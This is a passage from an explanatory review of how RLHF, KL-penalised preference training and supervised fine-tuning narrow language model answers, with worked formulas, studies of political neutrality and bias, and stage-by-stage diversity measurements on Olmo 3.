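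rate of change of ln(p(A) / p(B)) = p(A) × (r(A) − average reward) − p(B) × (r(B) − average reward)

Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 40% and 30%, and bad answers make up the remaining 30%. Good answers get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.7 and both good answers exceed it by 0.3. But the more common one gets a push of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, against 0.09 for the other, so its lead grows. If we follow the equation forward, the good answers are at 71% and 28% when bad answers have fallen to 1%, and the split is 85% to 15% when bad answers have fallen to 0.1%.

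Sinha and colleagues conclude that training to maximise expected reward inevitably makes a model collapse onto a few answers, even if the rewards are equal, but their equation supports a weaker claim about ties. As bad answers disappear, the average reward approaches the reward of the good ones and both pushes shrink towards zero, so the leading answer keeps gaining, but more and more slowly. If there are no bad answers, the equation predicts no change, and only random sampling can shift probability from one answer to another.

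Their simplest experiment has two goals with equal rewards on a grid, with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same batch, and added a bonus for varied actions. The model found both goals early but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly 100% of the time. If training had only made every path equally likely, that goal would have received 83% of attempts. An answer with many possible wordings might have a similar advantage over one that is hard to phrase.

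To remove the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the batch. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of puzzle with several valid solutions, keeping a KL penalty in both versions. Language models found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions after ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% after training with the adjusted rewards.

### Comparing the four explanations

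The four papers blame different parts of the same procedure.

| Explanation | Source of narrowing | What happens to two equally good answers | Effect of a larger β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | The KL penalty cannot protect variety separately from closeness to the reference model | Their reference odds stay the same | Majorities gain less |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | The rewards, reference model and β together define a concentrated target | Their reference odds stay the same | Reward gaps matter less, but ties do not change |
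| Zhang and colleagues | Raters favour familiar text | The more familiar answer gains | The bias has less effect |
| Sinha and colleagues | Training reinforces common answers more often | The more common answer gains | The penalty resists the drift more strongly |

A heavier penalty produces less narrowing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that without any penalty, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Slocum and colleagues object to the form of the penalty, which combines a reward for high entropy with a reward for text that is likely under the reference model. Because β sets the weight of both, a developer who wants more variety also has to accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. They propose giving the two parts separate weights. Their mathematics is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who start from the same solution.

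Typicality bias also works through that solution. Zhang and colleagues present it as a cause in the data that would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. They are correct, but the size of the effect depends on α/β. At β = 1, with α = 0.6, the 60/40 split would become only 66/34. Better preference data could remove raters' bias toward the familiar, but a small β would still turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

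The real conflict is over answers with equal rewards. In the target that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, these answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, while Sinha and colleagues argue that training drives those odds apart. In theory, the penalty largely settles this, because for any β above zero the training score has a single maximum, and any drift between tied answers lowers the score. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty counteracts it. In practice, a small β pulls the odds back only weakly, and a run may end long before it has corrected an early drift.

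The runs that printed only 1 or only 2 fit this combined account better than either paper's account alone. The target would have preserved the starting odds, but nearly every run stopped printing one of the numbers. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe explains why a lead grows, because it favours whichever number is ahead. A run that ends on 2 therefore probably also depended on chance in its early samples.

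### Why real models fall short of the formula

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. The mathematics is right and rules out collapse in the strict sense, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter to a user. In the car example at β = 0.1, the two strong answers together appear about once in 29,000 attempts, so a person who asked the question a hundred times would almost certainly see neither. The argument also applies only with a KL penalty, and Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage had none.

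A stronger objection is that training stops before a model reaches the target. In an idealised procedure, every step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and rescales. After 20 steps, the multipliers have built up to exp(2 × reward), which is exactly the solution for β = 0.5. After 100 steps, the model matches the solution for β = 0.1. Although this procedure has no penalty, stopping early gives much the same protection as setting a larger β. Real algorithms don't follow this pattern exactly, and they change parameters that affect every prompt, so they can't adjust the answers to one question independently.

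A test on ordinary chat suggests that practice can differ greatly from the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real user prompts with a separate reward model, using two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, both changes well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about an eighth, while variety in short word sequences rose. So near-total collapse on a task with two correct answers doesn't imply the same in conversation.

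Much longer training can cause a different failure from the narrowing in the formula, which moves probability towards answers that score well and are already plausible under the reference model. *ECHO* (2026) reports that 14 of 17 base models suffered "vocabulary collapse" when preference training ran for up to six times a standard length of 504 steps. It tested for output stuck on families of related words and for other degenerate text. This shows that developers have practical reasons to stop early, and that the models people use come from runs of limited length.

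A model's answers can narrow without reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats preference training and best-of-N selection as two ways of shifting probability towards high-reward answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N drafts and a reward model picks the best, as in Ganguli and colleagues' system with 16 drafts. If balanced answers score highest and make up 40% of drafts, a set of four drafts includes at least one balanced answer 87% of the time, and a set of sixteen does 99.97% of the time. With sixteen drafts, the user therefore sees almost only balanced answers, although the model that wrote the drafts has not changed.

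### How supervised fine-tuning can also narrow answers

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, with no rewards and no majority to amplify. That loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. But SFT data usually contains only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't show that other writers would have answered differently. If the single example answer about cars is balanced, a model that gives balanced answers 40% of the time has a loss of 1.32 bits on the choice of what kind of text to write, and a model that always gives them has a loss of zero.

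A model can still learn about variety from other prompts. If 70 of 100 similar questions have balanced answers and 30 have strong ones, it can learn a 70/30 split. But small samples tend to make the learned distribution too narrow, even when they are unbiased. Suppose a model simply copies the split in a random sample of n answers, when the true split is 70/30. The chance that two of its answers match, which is 58% for the true split, is then on average

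0.58 + 0.42 / n

With one example, the model always repeats itself. The chance that it repeats itself falls to 79% with two examples, 62% with ten, and 58.4% with a hundred. In every case, the probability of each answer is correct when averaged across copies of the model, but any one copy is usually skewed toward some answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. They divide the expected excess of matching answers into three parts. Two of these, the square of any systematic error and the random variation between training runs, make answers more alike. The third is positive or negative depending on whether the model's systematic error shifts it towards answers that are already common in the target population. This third part can outweigh the other two, so SFT on limited data may leave a model too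 narrow or too varied.

They also trained four small tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

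Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that training on more SFT examples made models' output less varied. They asked models for stories and had another model label features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. The better a model fitted its instruction data, the less these features varied from story to story. The researchers argue that SFT teaches a model both how to respond to a request and what to write about, and that instruction data covers a much narrower range of subjects than the web.

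The two results are consistent because the training data differed. Skobelev and colleagues trained on many people's answers to the same questions, so fitting the data more closely restored human variety. Instruction data often comes from a few writers or, as with Olmo 3, from other AI models, so a model that fits it more closely picks up its limited range. The SFT model then usually becomes the reference model for preference training, so any answer that SFT has made rare starts at a disadvantage.

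## Why is the favoured answer often neutral, and when is it not?

Preference training moves probability towards whatever earns the highest reward, and the formula does not favour neutral answers. In the example about banning cars, the balanced answer was the most likely after training because we gave it a reward of 1 and the strong answers 0. If we swap the rewards of the balanced answer and "strong yes", the same training at β = 0.1 produces a model that calls for a ban 99.98% of the time. The neutrality of tuned models must therefore come from what raters and developers reward.

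### An answer that is nobody's favourite

Suppose half of the raters want cars banned from city centres and half don't. Each rater values a strong answer for their own side at 1 and a strong answer for the other side at −1. They all value a balanced answer at 0.8, almost as much as a strong answer for their own side.

We can apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each group and average the results. A rater who wants a ban chooses the balanced answer over "strong yes" 45% of the time, because they value it 0.2 less. A rater who opposes a ban chooses it 86% of the time, because they value it 1.8 more. Overall, the balanced answer wins 65% of its comparisons with "strong yes" and, by symmetry, 65% of those with "strong no".

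A reward model that learns from these comparisons scores the balanced answer 0.64 points higher than either strong answer. If all three answers started out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 makes the balanced answer about 590 times as likely as either strong answer. The trained model gives the balanced answer 99.7% of the time, even though every rater prefers one of the strong answers.

Now suppose 60% of raters want a ban, and everyone values the balanced answer at 0, perhaps because they find it evasive. "Strong yes" then wins 55% of comparisons with the balanced answer and 58% with "strong no", so the majority's answer is favoured.

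| Answer | Even split, balanced worth 0.8, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.1 | 60/40 split, balanced worth 0, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong yes | 25.7% | 0.2% | 38.9% | 81.2% |
| Balanced | 48.6% | 99.7% | 33.0% | 15.7% |
| Strong no | 25.7% | 0.2% | 28.0% | 3.0% |

(In the 60/40 case no set of rewards matches all three win rates exactly, so these figures use the best fit to equal numbers of each comparison.)

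How much raters value a balanced answer matters more than exactly how they split. With 60% of raters in favour of a ban, the balanced answer still beats "strong yes" as long as raters value it above about 0.23. If they value it at 0.8, the majority has to reach 88% before "strong yes" wins. We should therefore expect neutral answers when raters are divided but don't mind balance, and one-sided answers when nearly all raters agree or when they dislike hedging.

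### Rules that ask for neutrality

Developers influence how neutral a model is instead of leaving it to raters' tastes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers already encouraged early feedback-trained models to refuse to take a stance on contentious issues. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed rules on this.

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) still described as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. In one worked example, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved answer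 gives arguments for (public revenue and fairness) and against (capital flight and weaker investment), and ends by saying that tax rates involve a balance between several goals. When a user insists that the model pick a side, one approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin.

These rules also specify where neutrality is wrong. The model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and should follow the evidence on factual questions. When someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is yes, and OpenAI lists as a violation a reply that calls this a complex question with many perspectives. Even on disputed matters, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

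Neutrality is only the default. If a user asks for an argument that buildings should have at most three storeys, the model should write it. A company that builds a product on the model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral about things that some people consider morally wrong.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets much the same default. Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, generally not volunteer political opinions. Companies that build on Claude can change this default too.

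Anthropic also trains for neutrality directly. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to a written list of traits. Anthropic has included political traits since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In the formula, this raises the reward for balanced answers, whatever raters would have preferred.

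Anthropic's other method is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation on Claude.ai. These instructions don't change the model, but Anthropic found that they can make a substantial difference to its answers. So some of the neutrality that users see may come from the prompt rather than from training.

These efforts have political reasons as well as principled ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against what it called "woke AI".

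### How the companies test themselves

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as a request to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to defend the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, giving high marks for even-handedness when both responses in a pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

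These scores measure symmetry rather than neutrality. A model that writes a fierce essay for whichever side the user names can get full marks. Anthropic separately measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views, and the highest figure it gives is 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1. That is unsurprising, since many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or an argument for one position. The test therefore measures steerability, how well a model takes up a viewpoint on request, more than it measures the default answer.

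The ranking also has weaknesses. Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without them. When GPT-5 graded the responses instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two graders agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on the definition of political bias, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition.

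OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing the default answer. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. One charged version asks why the military isn't used against an "invasion" at the border, and another why the country funds "racist border militarization". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

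- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reports bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% lower for the newer GPT-5 models. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and those with liberal wording had a stronger effect than those with conservative wording. Where bias appeared, the model had usually expressed a personal opinion, covered the sides unequally or amplified the user's language.

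OpenAI estimates from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This number is small partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of those responses.

Both companies graded their own products by standards they had written, and neither tested a base model. Their results are good evidence that current models largely follow the rules for neutrality when they can answer at length. We need studies that compare models before and after tuning to find out what it changed.

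### Neutral answers before and after tuning

The tuned models in Osman and colleagues' comparison chose "neutral" more often than their base versions when asked about politicians' posts. The table shows how large the difference was.

| Share of answers that were "neutral" | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect developers' efforts to encourage neutrality. The direction of the change fits the usual account, but even the tuned Gemma model gave some other answer 78% of the time. The table counts only the most likely label for each prompt, so a base model could have given "neutral" a probability of 30% on every post without the table ever counting it. The underlying probabilities may therefore have changed by more or by less than the table shows.

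The neutral answers also rarely stayed the same when Osman and colleagues compared stances across multiple-choice questions, replies and comments. Nearly all the stances that did stay the same supported or opposed the post. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, consistently supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%. It consistently supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%.

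On American posts, most models favoured the Democrats, who were in opposition, and opposed the Republicans. A model may have objected to an insult or an unsupported claim in a particular post, so this doesn't show that it would favour the Democrats on every question. Osman and colleagues warn against reading the results as party loyalty. Some models had a different tilt. For example, DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any political group, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than a political position.

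A model that writes freely can also present several views in one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) studied this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They used 434 yes/no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions, many from online forums. Each model answered each question five times.

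One of their examples is the question of what medicine to take for a cold. The base model gave five answers, including one about painkillers, one recommending a hot bath and rest, one warning about antibiotics, and a fragment of computer data listing doses. A single answer from the chat model covered painkillers, decongestants, fluids, rest and the warning about antibiotics, but left out the data fragment.

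GPT-4 then sorted the answers to the yes/no questions by whether they argued for yes, no, both or something else. Most of the base model's answers argued for yes or no, and relatively few presented both sides. The chat model's answers shifted strongly towards "both", and its five answers to each question were much more consistent in stance. Entropy across answers therefore fell, while individual answers covered a wider range of views. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from "distributional" pluralism, where variety appears across many samples, to "Overton" pluralism, where one response covers the range of reasonable views.

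In the car example, if only balanced answers cover both sides, one base answer gives the reader both sides 40% of the time. Five base answers together do so 97% of the time, because a strong yes and a strong no also cover both sides when no answer is balanced. A model that always gives the balanced answer covers both sides in one response, although its entropy over the four kinds of text is zero.

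Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed anything useful. On the open-ended questions, base answers that contained information missing from the chat model's answer tended to get low marks for helpfulness. They conclude that most of the lost variety was irrelevant or poor. However, GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness, so the loss of an unusual opinion would have seemed unimportant if GPT-4 considered that opinion unhelpful. The chat model's answers to the yes/no questions were also about eleven times as long as the base model's, which gave them far more room to cover both sides. An answer that GPT-4 labels "both" may still give one side better arguments.

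### What happens when a model has to choose

A model trained with human feedback can give answers that are far from neutral when it must choose from fixed options instead of writing a long, balanced answer. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the option letters with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, then the US president, was over 99%.

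No large group of people answers like this, and the similarity scores show the effect. For each question, the score is

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives averages over all the questions for text-davinci-003 and for davinci, an OpenAI base model.

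| Group | Base (davinci) | Tuned (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was less similar than the base model to every group, including liberals. People cite this study as evidence of a shift to the left because the base model was closest to moderates and the tuned model to liberals. But a model can agree with most liberals on most questions and still match liberals badly as a group. If a group splits 70/30 on a question with two options, a model that splits 50/50 scores 0.8 for similarity, while one that always gives the majority answer scores only 0.7.

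To test this, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution of answers so that it concentrated on the most common one. The tuned model's answers matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates much better than the actual ones. The researchers describe the model's answers as close to a caricature of those groups.

We would expect this from the amplification of majorities. If approval and disapproval start out equally likely, producing 99% approval takes only a 61% preference among raters at β = 0.1, and just over 52% at β = 0.02. OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or identified the raters, so these figures show only that the raters needn't have been close to unanimous.

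OpenAI's tuned models most resembled liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this broadly fits the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and often had degrees, though they don't claim that the raters caused the shift. Two of their results count against the simple rule that feedback makes models liberal. AI21's tuned model had much the same political profile as the base models, and text-davinci-003 agreed most with conservatives on religion.

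Using test questions written by language models, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF made models express stronger political views. Santurkar and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that feedback-trained models often took positions associated with the left, for example on gun rights. Stronger views are the opposite of what the usual account predicts, but questions that ask a model to agree or disagree leave little room for neutrality. Rozado's political tests, which placed most tuned models left of centre, have the same limitation.

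*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of base and tuned models, and the researchers have since extended it to models from 2026. They used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and placed each model on a scale derived from voters' answers. On the 2022 questions, self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each.

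All three base models were fairly near the centre, although Llama 3.1 70B was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. The tuned versions all moved towards the Democrats, and on the 2022 questions they clustered around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average.

| Shift towards the Democrats, in points | 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
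| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the models' partisan positions. Their evidence that positions change is good, but the base models' starting positions are less certain. They excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. The other three mostly gave the same answer in both orders, which rules out that bias. But a model biased towards the word "Support" would also pass this check, and it would land near the centre on any survey that mixes liberal and conservative proposals. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training, because the tuned models had been through both.

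They report, too, that tuning made the models' positions more consistent with one another. To measure this, they coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance. If a share c of the answers is conservative,

variance = 4 × c × (1 − c)

The variance is 1 for an even mix and 0 when every answer is on one side. The 43 tuned models in the main study averaged 0.60 (an 18/82 split), while the median voter scored 0.79 (27/73). A model that moves from an even mix to mostly liberal answers becomes more consistent by definition, so this finding adds little to the shift to the left. Moore and colleagues found the base models more consistent when they measured agreement between closely related questions.

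All the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with voters were on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the least liberal, was slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. But a model's position depended heavily on the task. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models when it answered as a voter, and among the most conservative when it voted on bills as a member of Congress.

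Averages also hid differences between issues. About half of the models' positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat's, especially on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, while only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large had liberal positions on abortion and immigration but a strongly conservative one on policing.

These prompts asked the model to pretend to be a voter, so its answers may partly reflect its picture of voters, which may be exaggerated. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) had models place the two American parties on scales from an election survey. The models overstated the parties' positions relative to both where the parties' own supporters placed themselves and where people thought the parties stood. But Aldahoul and colleagues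 found broadly similar answers without the instruction to pretend, so role-play is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### How a neutral model can also lean

A model can give balanced answers by default and still lean to one side when it has to choose, because the default depends on how much more reward the balanced answer gets than the others, while the lean depends on the gap between the two sides. Suppose a reward model gives a balanced answer 1 point, a left-wing answer 0.2 and a right-wing answer 0. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the trained model gives the balanced answer 99.96% of the time. If a multiple-choice question removes the balanced option and the other rewards carry over, the remaining gap of 0.2 points is enough for the model to choose the left-wing answer 88% of the time.

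Some reward models do have such a gap. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) scored pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements with open-source reward models, which gave the left-leaning ones higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but these also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. The test only compared left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones, so it can't show whether the reward models would have scored a balanced answer above both.

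The behaviour of tuned models fits this explanation. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several refused to take a position on many of the questions. Those that still answered most of them gave broadly the same answers as they had as voters. Claude models show the contrast too. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, while the next version, when answering as a voter, gave answers close to those of weak Democrats.

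Conversations with voters suggest that a lean of this kind may have little influence when nobody asks the model to take a side. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Telling the model to argue for one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no persuasive effect in the ordinary conversations, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

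Researchers disagree about whether developers could remove the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that they can't without giving up the usual training aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, because these involve values that correlate strongly with left-wing or liberal principles. This is an argument from definitions, and it depends on how developers interpret "harmless". The size of the lean varies with the developer. AI21's tuned model barely moved from the base models' profile. Aldahoul and colleagues found xAI's Grok models the most conservative on average, but no model in their comparison with voters reached the Republican side of the scale.

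## How much narrower do answers become, and at which stage of training?

RLHF got its reputation for narrowing answers partly through a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models. In 2022 Janus, one of the writers behind the view of base models as simulators, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real. The model kept replying that there was no one answer to this question, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Another researcher who sent the same question got that reply only about 36% of the time. Janus also asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Janus mistakenly attributed the narrower answers to RLHF.

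OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, according to documentation it published in late November 2022. The training data were demonstrations that people had written and model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7 for quality. Janus corrected the post. Researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where Janus had done the work, then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. On four prompts involving random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models, and on another prompt it had the lowest entropy of the three.

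Four prompts are too few to show that RLHF leaves variety intact, and one user who had both models write poems found those of text-davinci-003 far more alike. Measuring the entropy of a single token can also miss sameness that a reader would notice. Researchers at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive text, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Because such stories can reach the wedding in many different ways, the entropy of each next word can be high even though the stories all end alike.

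### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure variety by drawing several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The simplest comparison, a lexical one, counts the distinct words and short word sequences in the set, then adjusts for length, because longer answers repeat more. Two answers can score as very different even if one only rephrases the other.

Semantic distance is meant to catch such paraphrases. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the answers are unrelated. The semantic distance is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers.

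Researchers can also convert entropy into an effective number of distinct answers:

effective number = 2^H

If a model uses four answers equally often, its entropy H is 2 bits and the effective number is 4. In the example about banning cars, the base model's entropy is 1.87 bits, or 3.7 effective kinds of text. Training at β = 0.5 reduces it to 0.62 bits, or 1.5 effective kinds.

That calculation needs predefined categories. The Vendi score avoids this by applying the same idea to a table of similarities between answers. It is 1 for a set of identical answers and 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 count as about 1.5 answers, so a score of 1.8 doesn't mean that a model alternates between two opinions.

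The choice of measure can change which training stage appears to narrow answers most. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in each token prediction from variety among whole answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### The first controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first careful comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with PPO started from the SFT model, with β = 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

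The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, which uses another model to classify whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Because the RLHF model started as the SFT model, the extra narrowing must come from the reinforcement learning stage. But Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's variety, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

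The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than the SFT model's. The reward model's preferences can't fully explain this. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 drafts by the SFT model, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning.

Kirk and colleagues report a result that fits the usual account less well. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. They suspect that their measures are suited to short texts, and RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which complicates the comparison.

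They also tried values of β from 0.01 to 1. A heavier penalty made the summaries less varied, although in theory it should have kept them closer to those of the more varied SFT model. The runs with a heavy penalty must therefore have ended some way from their target, and they generally produced worse summaries too.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, does include a base model. It compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The models belong to three lines that share one base model:

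- Think, which reasons at length before it answers
- Instruct, which answers directly
- RL-Zero, six models that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning

In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic variety, and DPO removed another 4% of the original amount. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. The table shows how much variety remained at each stage, averaged over the tasks.

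| Share of the base model's semantic variety | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the data. Two AI models wrote all the answers in Think's SFT data, while Instruct's came from a wider set of sources. Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model. That model had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and further SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%. So SFT narrowed the answers with one dataset and widened them with another, although some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had collapsed.

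The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models in both the Think and Instruct lines. The average semantic distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The two measures are not independent, since both are calculated from the same similarities. If all 16 answers were equally similar, distances of 0.32 and 0.12 would give effective numbers of 4.2 and 1.9.

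On story prompts, Think's semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who compared only the wording would conclude that training had made the stories much more varied.

Answers to contested questions lost more variety than answers on most other tasks. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different viewpoints or incoherence.

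Reasoning before answering does not explain why the Think models' answers are narrow. When Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning, accuracy dropped on the harder tasks, but the variety of the answers did not recover.

All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1 for the base model. The lower setting probably reduces variety more in the base model than in the tuned models, whose probabilities are already concentrated.

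### What the 93% figure means

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence about how RLHF affects variety, because RL-Zero's rewards came from automatic checks rather than human preferences. The result also varied with the type of check. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for code kept 88%.

RL-Zero had also changed less than the other two lines. Its models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics questions on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, as we would expect if they were equally good. A model that behaves much like its base model will naturally keep most of the base model's variety.

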